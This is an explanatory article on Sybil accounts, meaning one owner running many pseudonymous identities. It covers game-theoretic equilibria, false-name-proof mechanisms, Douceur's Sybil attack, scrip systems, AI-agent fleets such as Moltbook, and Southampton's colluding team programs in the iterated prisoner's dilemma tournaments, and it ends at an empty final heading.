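# Sybil accounts in pseudonymous games: what happens when one actor plays as many

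## What game theory assumes about players, and what a Sybil account is

A Sybil account is one of several accounts that appear to belong to different participants in a game, vote, market or computer network but have the same owner. An account is any name under which someone takes part. Its owner is the person or organisation that controls it and benefits from what it does. Researchers also call an account an identity, an identifier or a pseudonym, and some call the owner a principal. Sybil accounts are possible wherever participation is pseudonymous, meaning everybody sees the accounts but nobody can be sure who owns them.

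Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Its standard results take the list of players as given. If a theorist counts each account as a separate player when some accounts share an owner, those results can fail to hold.

### Games, equilibria and mechanisms

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a plan of what to do in every situation that may come up, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards. Players need not be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as possible agents. Each of these can be described as having preferences and acting on them, but an account cannot, because it is only a name.

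The example from here on is a small election from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010). Ann prefers alternative A, and Ben and Beth prefer B. The alternative with more votes wins, and each voter gets a payoff of 1 if their preferred alternative wins and 0 if it loses.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player does as well as possible given what the others are doing. This rules out only the gains that a player can make by switching alone. The paper proves that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options. In the small election, honest voting is a Nash equilibrium because B wins by two votes to one and nobody can get a better result by switching alone. All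 three voting for A is also an equilibrium. Ben dislikes that result, but if he alone switches to B, A still wins by two to one.

Dominance is a stronger requirement than equilibrium. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. (Under Nash's own stricter definition, it must do better in every case.) When there are two alternatives, honest voting is dominant, since a vote for B can never hurt B. Ben therefore has no reason to vote for A, even if doing so is part of an equilibrium.

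A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report into an outcome. Majority rule, auctions and rating systems are all mechanisms. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof. Here it also picks the outcome with the larger total payoff, 2 for B against 1 for A.

Now Ann opens two more accounts and votes for A with all three. A wins by three votes to two. Majority rule is still strategy-proof in the sense just given, because none of the five accounts could do better by voting differently. The guarantee holds at the account level, where each account counts as a player. It has nothing to offer at the owner level, where Ann and her three accounts are one player, and where opening accounts is one of the things she can do. (A mechanism in which no owner gains by using more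 than one account is false-name-proof; majority rule is not.)

### Three things that "independent" can mean

Nash's theory excludes coalitions and assumes that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating. These conditions usually hold together, but when one actor owns several players, some can hold without the others.

Game theory assumes three things about players. First, each player has its own payoff, which may be the same as another player's. Ben and Beth want the same result but are still two players, because the result can go well or badly for each of them. Second, each player picks a strategy while taking the others' strategies as fixed. Third, a description of a game has to include what each player knows when choosing, and one player does not automatically know what another knows.

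Accounts with the same owner have no separate interests, so the owner's payoff replaces theirs. How to calculate that payoff depends on the game. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) adds up the payoffs of an owner's accounts and subtracts the cost of creating them. This suits a reward that the system pays to each account separately. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) takes the value of everything the owner's accounts have won together and subtracts everything they pay. The difference matters to someone who buys a left shoe with one account and a right shoe with another, because the pair is worth more than the two shoes valued separately. In the election, adding up the accounts' payoffs would be a mistake, since a win for A is worth 1 to Ann however many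 accounts she voted with.

The accounts also don't normally choose separately, because one owner sets all their strategies together. Suppose the accounts "Ben" and "Beth" belonged to one person who prefers B. The silly equilibrium, in which everybody votes for A, would then collapse because this owner would switch both votes at once and B would win. So an equilibrium among accounts need not be an equilibrium among owners. An owner can restore some separation by letting different employees or programs run different accounts, but they would still follow the owner's instructions.

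The condition about information may still hold when accounts share an owner. Ann remembers what she has read under each of her names, so she uses the same information in all her accounts. But an owner who runs two programs can keep each from receiving what the other has received. Outsiders lack the most useful fact, which is who owns which accounts. Yokoo and colleagues include this in their model: each bidder has a set of identifiers that doesn't overlap with any other bidder's, and both the contents of that set and how much the bidder values the goods are private, so the auctioneer knows neither.

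Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe what different theories assume about players in terms of the price of a second account. Ordinary mechanism design amounts to assuming that this price is infinite for everyone. Research on Sybil attacks usually makes a second account free or affordable for one attacker and infinitely expensive for all the honest participants, while research on false names mostly makes it free for everybody. An infinite price is a fair approximation for a roll call in a parliament, but it is badly wrong for a web poll that asks for an e-mail address.

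### Why nobody can simply check

The term "Sybil" comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, gave the name to the forging of multiple identities. Brian Zill, his colleague at Microsoft Research, had suggested it, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. An older word, "pseudospoofing", did not catch on.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files and do work for one another without a central server. Some of the computers may be broken or hostile, so these networks keep copies of a file on several computers or split a secret among them. This precaution is worthless if those computers are really one computer under several names. Douceur claims that, without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, an unfamiliar participant can always present more than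 one identity, except under conditions that no large network can meet.

Without an authority to vouch for strangers, a participant can learn about them only from its own tests or from what other participants report. A test can show that two accounts belong to different people only if it demands something that one person could not do alone. If the small election sends every account a computing puzzle at the same moment, and each puzzle keeps an ordinary laptop busy until the polls close, Ann can still get her three votes with a machine three times as powerful. In general, an owner with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can keep up ρ accounts. If accounts instead solve their puzzles whenever they happen to register, there is no limit to the number of accounts Ann can create with one ordinary laptop, because it can finish one puzzle on Monday and start the next on Tuesday.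 Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can keep demanding excerpts from data that the account is supposed to store, so the space never becomes free. However, this requires honest participants to fill most of their disks with test data.

Relying on accepted accounts to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out Sybil accounts either. Suppose the network accepts a newcomer once q accepted accounts have vouched for it. An attacker who has obtained q accounts, by whatever means, can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with the weakest machine in the network can get multiple accounts accepted if the honest participants test newcomers at different times. It divides the participants into groups of q and presents a different account to each group in turn. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it can get 100 accounts accepted.

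A network can do without an authority only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everybody tests every account at the same time, and an account needs more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system.

The proofs are nearly trivial, as Douceur himself says. The claim depends on his judgement that large systems cannot satisfy these conditions, for which he offers general reasons but no measurements. That judgement seems safe for the open internet, where a phone and a data centre can each hold an account. It assumes that participants are strangers who know each other only through messages. Douceur deliberately leaves direct cables between machines out of his model, because a cable already identifies what is at the other end. Three people voting by show of hands in one room also have no Sybil problem. Otherwise, the model makes defence easier by assuming that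 messages always arrive, encryption works, and nobody can flood the network.

A system may rely on an authority that nobody appointed. One storage system that Douceur discusses derives each machine's identity from its internet address, so it relies on the body that hands out addresses, whether or not its users know this. Even a limited number of Sybil accounts can be a serious problem. If a system can tolerate a third of its accounts being hostile, and each hostile owner can run ten, it can tolerate only one hostile owner in thirty.

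Careful inspection may not expose the extra accounts, even though Douceur calls them "counterfeit". *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for AI agents, describes a Sybil swarm as made up of distinct and individually valid identities. Each of Ann's three accounts may have a working e-mail address and a spotless record, and only the impression that they belong to three people is false. A company that runs two accounts and says so on both therefore has no Sybil accounts.

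### Collusion, whitewashing, rented accounts and copies

Collusion is coordination between different owners, each with their own interests. Yokoo and colleagues treat bidding under false names as a very restricted form of collusion, and one that is easier to carry out because another e-mail address costs almost nothing, while a partner has to be found. This is mathematically reasonable, but their own examples show that protection against false-name bidding gives no protection against collusion between different owners, or the reverse.

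An auction can prevent bidders from gaining by collusion but not by opening extra accounts, or the reverse. If a seller fixes a price and draws the winner at random from everyone who bids above it, no group of bidders gains by lying together, but one bidder with ten accounts gets ten entries in the draw. The reverse can happen under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, where each winner pays whatever its presence costs the other bidders. Suppose two goods are for sale. One bidder values them at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. Neither gains from a second account. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite, pays 8 and is left with a surplus of 2. If each pretends to have no use for the other's favourite, both pay nothing and have a surplus of 10. Each bidder's lie lowers only the price the other pays, so each has to trust the other to lie too, whereas a person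 with two accounts controls both.

So what if Ann opens no accounts and asks two cousins to vote for A? The count is the same, three to two, and nobody who looks only at the accounts could tell the difference. As long as the cousins can change their minds, there are still five voters, and Ann has done some persuading. If they hand over their passwords and forget about the election, she decides what the accounts do and gains from it, and for this vote they are hers. (Controlling accounts that were verified as belonging to other, real people goes by the name of puppeteering.)

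Whitewashing means dropping an account with a bad record and coming back under a new one. It helps where people remember how an account has behaved. Because the accounts are used one after another, it would not help Ann in a single election, where she needs three votes at once. The literature does not always separate whitewashing from Sybil attacks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts escaping a bad reputation among the uses of a Sybil attack. Whitewashing can also turn into a Sybil attack. For example, someone banned from a forum might return under a new name, then vote twice in the same poll when the ban on the old account lapses a year later.

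A rented account is registered by one person and used by another. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that when accounts are bought from third parties, the price follows supply and demand, so one buyer's cost depends on how many accounts the other buyers want. During the rental, the tenant makes the decisions and receives the gains, so several accounts rented by one tenant are Sybil accounts even though a different real person registered each of them. A paid voter who keeps the password is harder to classify. If the ballot is secret, Beth could take Ann's money and still vote for B without Ann finding out. The payment is a bribe, and it belongs with collusion because Beth still chooses how to vote and has a preference about the result.

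Whether copies of one AI model are Sybil accounts depends on whom they work for. Reid and colleagues call a running agent with its own context an instance, and one specification can run as many instances. Two instances that bid on behalf of the same customer under unrelated names are Sybil accounts, but two that serve different customers are not, because each pursues a different owner's interests and, if the provider keeps the customers' data apart, has different information. Even so, instances with different owners may well make the same move in the same position without being instructed to, because agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots and errors, a condition that Reid and colleagues call model monoculture.

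Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how far the number of accounts can exceed the number of people behind them. After the security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public, its *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Reid and colleagues cite the figures more cautiously, as some evidence of fabricated identities. Their caution is justified because the average doesn't show how many agents a typical owner had, or how many of the registered agents ever did anything.

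A second account doesn't show bad intent either. People keep one name for work and another for questions about an illness, and operators of peer-to-peer networks run several identities for reliability. Conitzer and Yokoo think that requiring something like a social security number would doom most internet applications, because users fear identity theft or simply prefer to stay anonymous. The definition of a Sybil account doesn't include motive, and these accounts often do no harm. If Ann has three accounts but votes with only one, B correctly wins by two votes to one.

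## Equilibrium when players choose how many accounts to run

If Ann can open two more accounts before the election, so can Ben and Beth. If all three vote with three accounts each, B wins by six votes to three and Ann has gained nothing. The best number of accounts for an owner depends on how many the others open, so the number of accounts must be part of each owner's strategy.

### The Sybil extension of a game

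Mazorra Roig and Della Penna define the Sybil extension of any game whose rules treat all accounts alike. In the extension, each owner chooses how many accounts to enter and an action for each. The original rules give every account a payoff, and each owner receives the total payoff of their own accounts minus the cost of those accounts, which in the simplest case is a fixed amount c per account.

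Ordinary analysis assumes that the first account is free and the second infinitely expensive. Every owner then enters exactly one account, and the extension is the same as the original game. If the second account has a finite price, owners also have the option of running more than one, and an equilibrium of the original game may no longer be an equilibrium.

### Sharing a reward equally

Suppose a system shares a reward R equally among all participating accounts. This is roughly what happens when a promoter sells concert tickets below market price with a limit per buyer, or when a cryptocurrency project gives free tokens to its early users. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) notes that ticket resellers get round the limit by buying under many names, and that people have collected tokens the same way and then sold them.

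If all accounts share a reward R equally and each costs c to run, an owner with x accounts gets Rx/(x+y) − cx, where y is the number of accounts that belong to others. With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 per account and three other accounts, the owner gets 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 from one account and 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 from two. The owner does best with 14 accounts, which earn about 6.8 in total. Each of the three other accounts then earns about 0.5 instead of 2.4, so their owners have good reason to open more accounts too.

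To find where this ends, allow x to be a fraction for the moment. An extra account enlarges the owner's share of the reward but costs c, and the owner stops where the two balance. The owner's part of the reward grows with x at the rate Ry/(x+y)², so its best number of accounts satisfies Ry/(x+y)² = c. If n owners all choose the same x, then y = (n−1)x and x+y = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

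x = R(n−1)/(cn²).

For four owners, this comes to 18.75 accounts each. The 75 accounts cost 7.5 in total, which leaves 2.5 of the 10, or 0.625 per owner. In whole numbers, 19 accounts each is an equilibrium, and each owner keeps 0.6. (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that, in general, owners may have to choose at random between two neighbouring whole numbers.) If each owner ran one account, each would keep 2.4, but any of them could gain by opening more.

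With the same reward and cost, the formula gives the following results for different numbers of owners:

| Owners | Accounts per owner | Left of the 10 after costs | Left if everyone had one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 0.2 | 5 |

In equilibrium, the reward left after paying for accounts is always R/n. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna compare this with the full reward R and conclude that false identities reduce welfare by a factor of about n. For large groups, this comparison overstates the loss caused by extra accounts, because fifty honest owners would already spend half the reward on one account each, and a hundred would spend all of it. The calculation also assumes that owners know how many rivals they have, which is hard to know in a pseudonymous game.

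Cheaper accounts don't reduce total spending. Together, the owners spend nxc = R(n−1)/n, which doesn't depend on the price c of an account. If the price falls to a tenth, owners open ten times as many accounts. Whether the money is wasted depends on what it pays for. A registration fee goes to somebody, who may put it to good use, but electricity used to solve pointless puzzles is lost.

If accounts are free, there is no equilibrium. An owner can always increase their share by adding another account, so no number of accounts is a best reply. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply here because it covers only games with finitely many strategies. In practice, something other than money, such as time, limits the number of accounts. If registration closes at midnight, for example, every owner keeps registering accounts until then.

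### Paying for nodes and getting accounts

Economists call races like this Tullock contests, after Gordon Tullock, and have studied them since the 1970s. Each player's share of the prize equals their share of the total spending. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this contest to optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results there. A rollup treats a result as correct unless somebody objects within a set period, often a week. It is safe as long as at least one honest participant recomputes the results, but this work earns nothing while no one cheats. One remedy is to pay every registered account that can prove its operator did the computation. However, an operator can do the computation once and use it to claim payment for any number of accounts.

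Call the cost of running a node f, which an operator pays once, and the cost of each account c. The rollup would like n operators with one account each. A second account would raise an operator's share of the reward from 1/n to 2/(n+1), which is an increase of (n−1)/(n(n+1)). The operator has no reason to open it only if R(n−1)/(n(n+1)) is at most c. But the reward must also be large enough to cover everyone's costs, so R must be at least n(f+c). Both conditions can hold only if

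n ≤ 1 + 2c/f.

If an account costs as much as a node, the rollup can have at most three operators with one account each. A larger reward attracts more accounts but doesn't raise this limit, because an existing operator can add an account for c, while a newcomer must also pay f for a node. The limit holds for any reward that doesn't shrink as accounts are added. On Arbitrum One, a widely used rollup, Anchuri and colleagues put the cost of an account at $0.91 an hour, which allows two operators. If the record that each account must prove it knows were sixteen times longer, the limit would be 29. Their model assumes that operators don't sell each other the results of the computation, which cryptography alone can't guarantee.

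### Why an equilibrium among accounts can fail among owners

Shared ownership can upset an equilibrium even when nobody opens a new account, as it did when "Ben" and "Beth" belonged to one person. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets nothing instead of 1.

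Now suppose one owner controls two of the accounts. If the owner switches only one, its total falls from 2 to 0, but if it switches both, its total rises to 4. Switching both is a single change of plan for the owner, but a joint deviation by two players if each account is treated as a player.

A theorist who knows who owns each account can rewrite the game with the owners as the players. The result is an ordinary game with fewer players, each with more strategies. If the numbers of accounts and actions are finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium.

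Outsiders usually don't know which accounts share an owner. One response is to look for equilibria that no group of accounts can upset, whoever owns them. Robert Aumann defined one in 1959, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all become better off by changing their strategies together. A k-resilient equilibrium meets the same condition for groups of up to k players, so a 1-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

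This requirement is much stricter than an equilibrium among owners, because it also covers groups of strangers who would have to find and trust one another. Often no strategies meet it. Suppose three accounts divide ten coins. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect; otherwise nobody gets anything. For any division, the two accounts with the fewest coins can agree on another that takes some from the third and gives both of them more, so this game has no strong Nash equilibrium. But if Ann owns two of the three accounts, the game between the owners does have an equilibrium, in which both her accounts propose that she gets all ten coins.

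Partition equilibrium matches ownership more closely. It divides the players into fixed groups that don't overlap, and only members of the same group can change their strategies together. According to *Considerate Equilibrium* (2010), partition equilibria always exist in resource selection games, where each player picks a resource that gets worse for its users as more players choose it. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (2019) describes a resource selection game that has no equilibrium when every possible group can change strategies together.

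But these definitions treat the members of a group as separate people who each pursue their own interests. Suppose one account would gain 3 from a joint change and another would lose 1. Two strangers wouldn't agree to the change unless the winner compensated the loser, so an equilibrium can be 2-resilient even though this change is possible. Someone who owned both accounts would make the change, for a net gain of 2.

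Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, define a stricter version of k-resilient equilibrium, called strongly k-resilient, in which no group of up to k players can change strategies so that even one member gains. They wanted to cover cases in which one player controls the whole group, for example after hijacking several computers in a network. If no account in the group can gain, the group's total payoff can't rise either, so the equilibrium is safe against any owner of up to k accounts whose payoff is the sum of the accounts' payoffs. The definition is stricter than this requires, because it also rules out changes that raise one account's payoff by 1 and lower another's by 3, which no such owner would want to make.

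Abraham and colleagues also let the members of a group talk in private, because information can turn a bad gamble into a safe one. In one of their examples, a player can pass and get 1, or guess a secret bit and get 5 if right and −5 if wrong. A blind guess averages 0, but a player who learns the bit from someone who knows it can guess correctly and get 5. Accounts with one owner usually share such information from the start.

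Even strong resilience covers only accounts already in the game. Pan and colleagues point out that studies of collusion usually take the number of participants as fixed, whereas Sybil attacks add new ones. When accounts share a reward equally, an account's only action is to take part. No group of existing accounts can deviate, so the outcome is strongly resilient for groups of any size, but anyone can profit by opening another account.

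Whether honest participation is an equilibrium can depend on what players know about the number of participants. In *Reaching Distributed Equilibrium with Limited ID Space*, Bank, Sulamy and Waserman study a network that elects a leader by a fair lottery that every participant wants to win. Each has a different ID number between 1 and L. A participant can enter twice for free by making up a second number, but if somebody else has that number, the election fails, and nobody prefers that to an election that works. If we count a failed election as a loss, then with 100 numbers and 10 participants, cheating raises the chance of winning from 10% to about 16.5%. With 60 participants, it lowers the chance from 1.7% to 1.3%, because a made-up number is more likely to be taken. Suppose participants know only that there are at least t of them, and consider every total from t to L equally likely. Bank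 and colleagues prove that the smallest t for which honesty is an equilibrium lies between 20% and 21% of L.

### Scrip: accounts that breed more accounts

In the cases so far, extra accounts have only taken from others or wasted money. Kash, Friedman and Halpern, in *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), found that the effects of extra accounts are less simple in networks whose members do favours for one another, such as storing a file, and pay for them with an internal currency called scrip. Scrip is meant to stop members from taking favours without doing any.

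In each round of the model, one randomly selected member wants a favour, which costs one dollar of scrip. If this member has no money, nothing happens. Otherwise, the members who are able and willing to help volunteer, and one randomly chosen volunteer does the favour and earns the dollar. In the main numerical example, a member gains 1 unit of utility from receiving a favour and loses 0.08 from doing one. Members have no reason to accumulate money indefinitely, so each volunteers only when holding fewer than k dollars. An earlier analysis by the same researchers showed that there is at least an approximate equilibrium in which everyone follows such a rule.

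A second account doesn't bring in any starting money in this model, but it doubles the owner's chance of getting the job when it volunteers. How much this is worth depends on r, the owner's chance of earning a dollar in a round when it volunteers divided by its chance of needing to spend one. The owner's savings wander between 0 and k dollars, and in the long run the probability of holding i dollars is proportional to rⁱ. A request goes unserved only when the owner has nothing, so if somebody else is always available to help, the share of requests served is

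(r − rᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − rᵏ⁺¹),

or k/(k+1) if r = 1. With a threshold of 4 dollars, an owner with r = 0.5 has 48% of its requests served. At r = 1 the figure is 80%, and at r = 2 it is 97%. Doubling r once more, to 4, adds only about 3 percentage points.

Sybil accounts encourage more Sybil accounts because they take jobs that would have gone to others. As they spread, r falls for owners who have only one account, and a second account becomes much more useful to them. It gains 17 points for an owner with r = 1 and 32 points for an owner with r = 0.5. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to discourage extra accounts early. In the race for equal shares, crowding eventually makes a second account less useful. With the earlier reward of 10, a second account adds 1.4 to an owner's payoff if there are three other accounts, but less than 0.07 if there are 57.

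If only a few members have Sybil accounts, the membership as a whole can be better off. These members get jobs easily, so they need little in reserve. They reach their thresholds quickly and then stop volunteering, which leaves jobs for others. They also nearly always have a dollar to spend, so they ask for more favours, which other people are paid to do. In one calculated example, total welfare rises once each Sybil owner has at least two extra accounts, but members without extra accounts are worse off than before unless each Sybil owner has at least eight. The benefit disappears when too many members have Sybil accounts, because they compete with one another for jobs. In a similar example, it is gone by the time about a third of members have them.

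This is a poor reason to tolerate Sybil accounts, because when all members are alike, a designer can achieve at least the same total welfare without them by changing the amount of money in the system. Relying on them is also risky because they can make the system crash with less money in it. A scrip system crashes when it has so much money that everyone feels rich enough, nobody volunteers, and the currency becomes worthless. Without Sybil accounts, the system in the example works well until the average holding reaches between 10.25 and 10.5 dollars. If a fifth of the members open just one extra account each, it crashes at 9.5 dollars, which is close to the ideal amount without Sybil accounts. These figures come from equilibrium calculations with chosen parameters and fixed prices, so a real network might behave differently.

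In the same model, collusion between different people has a mostly good effect. Colluders who pool their money run out less often, so they need to work less, which leaves more jobs for everyone else. But if colluders can take on jobs for one another, each in effect becomes a Sybil account for the rest, with the consequences just described.

### Large markets and large owners

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) works out when a few extra accounts hardly matter in a large market that uses BRACE, a mechanism for exchanging bundles of indivisible goods without money. BRACE calculates artificial prices at which supply and demand roughly match. It is not fully strategy-proof, but it is "strategy-proof in the large". The most one account can gain by misreporting its preferences shrinks towards zero as the number of accounts n grows, at a rate close to 1/√n.

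That guarantee applies to individual accounts. Nag proves that it extends to owners if the largest share of accounts held by any one owner goes to zero as the market grows, because an owner can shift prices at most in proportion to its share. Someone with ten accounts has 1% of a market of 1,000 and 0.01% of a market of 100,000. But an owner that keeps a fixed share, such as 10%, has as much influence in the large market as in the small one. If it has a profitable way to influence prices, its gain from coordinated misreports doesn't vanish, however small the fixed share. Where accounts are cheap, an owner can keep up its share by opening more as the market grows.

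The proof assumes that demand responds smoothly to changes in who takes part and that only one set of prices balances the market. BRACE guarantees neither, and where these assumptions fail, a few accounts might move prices a lot. Nag also shows that BRACE's fairness guarantee doesn't extend to the accounts' owners, so an allocation can be unfair between owners even when no account has a justified complaint about another.

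Nag also shows that BRACE has no equilibrium if one owner's share of the accounts approaches 100%, the number of accounts grows without limit, and each account can expect at least some minimum amount of a good in fixed supply. This is because the accounts would eventually receive more of the good than exists. The same would happen if every account belonged to a different person, so the result is less informative about Sybil accounts than it first appears.

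Nag's main theorem depends on each owner's share of the accounts, so an owner with many accounts can still be harmless. If four owners compete for a reward and end up with 19 accounts each, each has a quarter of the total, the same share as if each had kept one account. If the roughly 17,000 known owners on Moltbook had equal numbers of accounts, each would control about 0.006% of the site's 1.5 million. If one of them then used a script to register another million, that owner would have 40% of the total.

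## Why accounts with one owner cooperate

An owner with a large share of the accounts can use that share only if the accounts act together. Different people often fail to cooperate even when they would all gain, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

### The prisoner's dilemma with one owner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is dominant, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two separate players both defect and get 1 each.

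Now suppose both accounts belong to Ann. She gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Switching one account to defection still adds 2 to that account's score, but it takes 3 from the other's, and both scores are hers. If she wants the highest total, she will have both accounts cooperate.

Ann owns both accounts and chooses both moves, so she doesn't have to enforce a promise between them. Two strangers who agreed to cooperate would each still gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need a contract, a deposit, or later rounds in which to retaliate.

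The owner also doesn't have to compensate an account that loses under her plan, provided she can spend the money from either account. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the best total would be 7, with one account defecting and the other cooperating. So accounts with one owner "cooperate" by carrying out the owner's plan, which may require one of them to defect.

The last advantage is secrecy. Two firms that fix prices have to talk to each other, and either can report the other later. Ann controls all of her accounts herself, so she doesn't need to talk to anyone and has no partner who could report her.

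What the accounts do still depends on what the owner wants. If only the highest-scoring account wins a prize, Ann should have one account defect and the other cooperate. The total drops from 6 to 5, but one account gets 5, the most any account can get. Some owners prefer their accounts to compete in earnest. When one of Ann's accounts meets somebody else's, she faces the ordinary dilemma again.

### The Southampton teams

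In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet for many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played this game against one another, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, won both times. Graham Kendall and two colleagues repeated the tournaments in 2004 and 2005 and let entrants submit several programs. Some events also had noise, meaning that the software occasionally played the opposite of the move a program had chosen.

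Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the rules their University of Southampton group used in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each team had one leader program, and the rest were helpers. When a helper met its leader, the helper cooperated in every round and the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the helper got 0. Helpers always cooperated with each other. Against outsiders, helpers always defected to keep rivals' scores down, while the leader played tit-for-tat.

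The programs could not exchange messages, so they recognised one another by their opening moves. Each began with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever the opponent did, and compared the opponent's opening with the team's codes. An outsider can match a short code by accident, but a long code leaves the leader fewer rounds to exploit helpers. Without noise, codes of about seven moves worked best.

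Noise makes long codes much less reliable. If each move goes wrong with probability 1/10, two programs that each open with a code of L moves recognise each other only if all 2L moves come out right, which has probability 0.9²ᴸ. This is 53% for three moves, the best length in the noisy tournament, and 23% for seven.

The team solved this problem with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable connections. The sender stretches a short code word into a longer sequence, chosen so that the receiver can still work out the word if a few moves are wrong. Rogers and colleagues calculated how well this would work with a noise level of 1/10:

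| Code | Opening moves | Chance of rejecting a random outsider | Chance that two teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error correction | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

Leaders and helpers had different codes, and every program kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved like one. A rival would have needed the leader's code to exploit the helpers, but it had little chance to learn the code because it met each program only once.

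Southampton won in 2004, when its best leader scored 13% more than the best program from any other entrant. Sources differ on how many programs it entered. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported 60 out of 223, and the University of Southampton gave no number in its announcement. Rogers and colleagues, writing for the team, say they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, just over half of all entries. Slany and Kienreich, who were rival entrants, also give 112 in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which makes that figure more credible than Grossman's 60. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton group, told Grossman that about 20 would have been enough.

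The next year's rules tested that by capping each institution at 20 programs. Southampton entered one team that used the BCH code, and the team's leader won the noisy event. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) reports that this leader averaged 433.8 points a match, 5% more than the runner-up, which led another team and averaged 414.1. The best program without helpers, one of Au's own, averaged 408.0.

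Au then recalculated the scores without some of the helpers on three teams, which had 19 each. Once he had removed nine from each team, Au's program overtook Southampton's leader for first place. Each further helper removed per team raised the score of Au's program by about 3.9 points and that of Southampton's leader by only 0.33. Much of the leader's advantage therefore came from helpers lowering everyone else's scores. Au had also entered 20 programs, but none gave up points to help another, and most rivals scored lower when he left his programs out.

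### Does the team win, or only its leader?

*Tit for Tat*, a 2004 blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the main objection to Southampton's victory. The average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, because the leaders' gains didn't make up for the helpers' losses. An entrant who wanted the highest team total would have done better to submit only copies of tit-for-tat. Southampton's strategy succeeded only because the tournament rewarded the single top score.

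When *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) reported the result on another blog, a reader asked how the helpers benefited. They don't benefit, and they don't need to, because their owner collects the prize. Another reader pointed out that the extra entries required no sacrifice, unlike soldiers or martyrs in real life.

The objection is sound when there is no noise. Two tit-for-tat programs already get 3 points each in every round, so they don't need a code, and a helper that lets its leader exploit it lowers their combined score from 6 to 5. Always defecting against outsiders also lowers a program's score. In a noise-free tournament among 18 standard programs, Rogers and colleagues found that a program that always defects averaged 2.175 points a round, compared with 2.647 for tit-for-tat.

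Noise changes both comparisons. When two tit-for-tat programs play each other, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. Over 200 rounds with a noise level of 1/10, they average about 2.27, while two helpers that recognise each other ignore accidents and average 2.89. Defecting against outsiders also no longer scores worse than playing tit-for-tat. In the noisy version of the same tournament, the program that always defects averaged 2.278 and tit-for-tat averaged 2.245.

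The writer of the CITP post said that a team would be impressive if its members averaged more than they would have by all playing tit-for-tat. Rogers and colleagues tested teams of different sizes, using the BCH code, against the 18 standard programs. These are the average scores per round over 1,000 noisy tournaments, with the share of wins from 500:

| Team size | Leader | Team average | Best competitor | Tournaments won by a team member |
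|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.282 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.306 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.330 | 2.256 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.349 | 2.218 | 96% |

When the team had three or more members, its average was higher than any competitor's score. Five tit-for-tat programs in the same tournament would have averaged about 2.25, so the team of five passes the test. But it passes because its members use a code to recognise each other, and having a leader still lowers the average. An owner who cared only about the total would keep the code and have all five programs cooperate with one another.

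### Rules meant to stop teams

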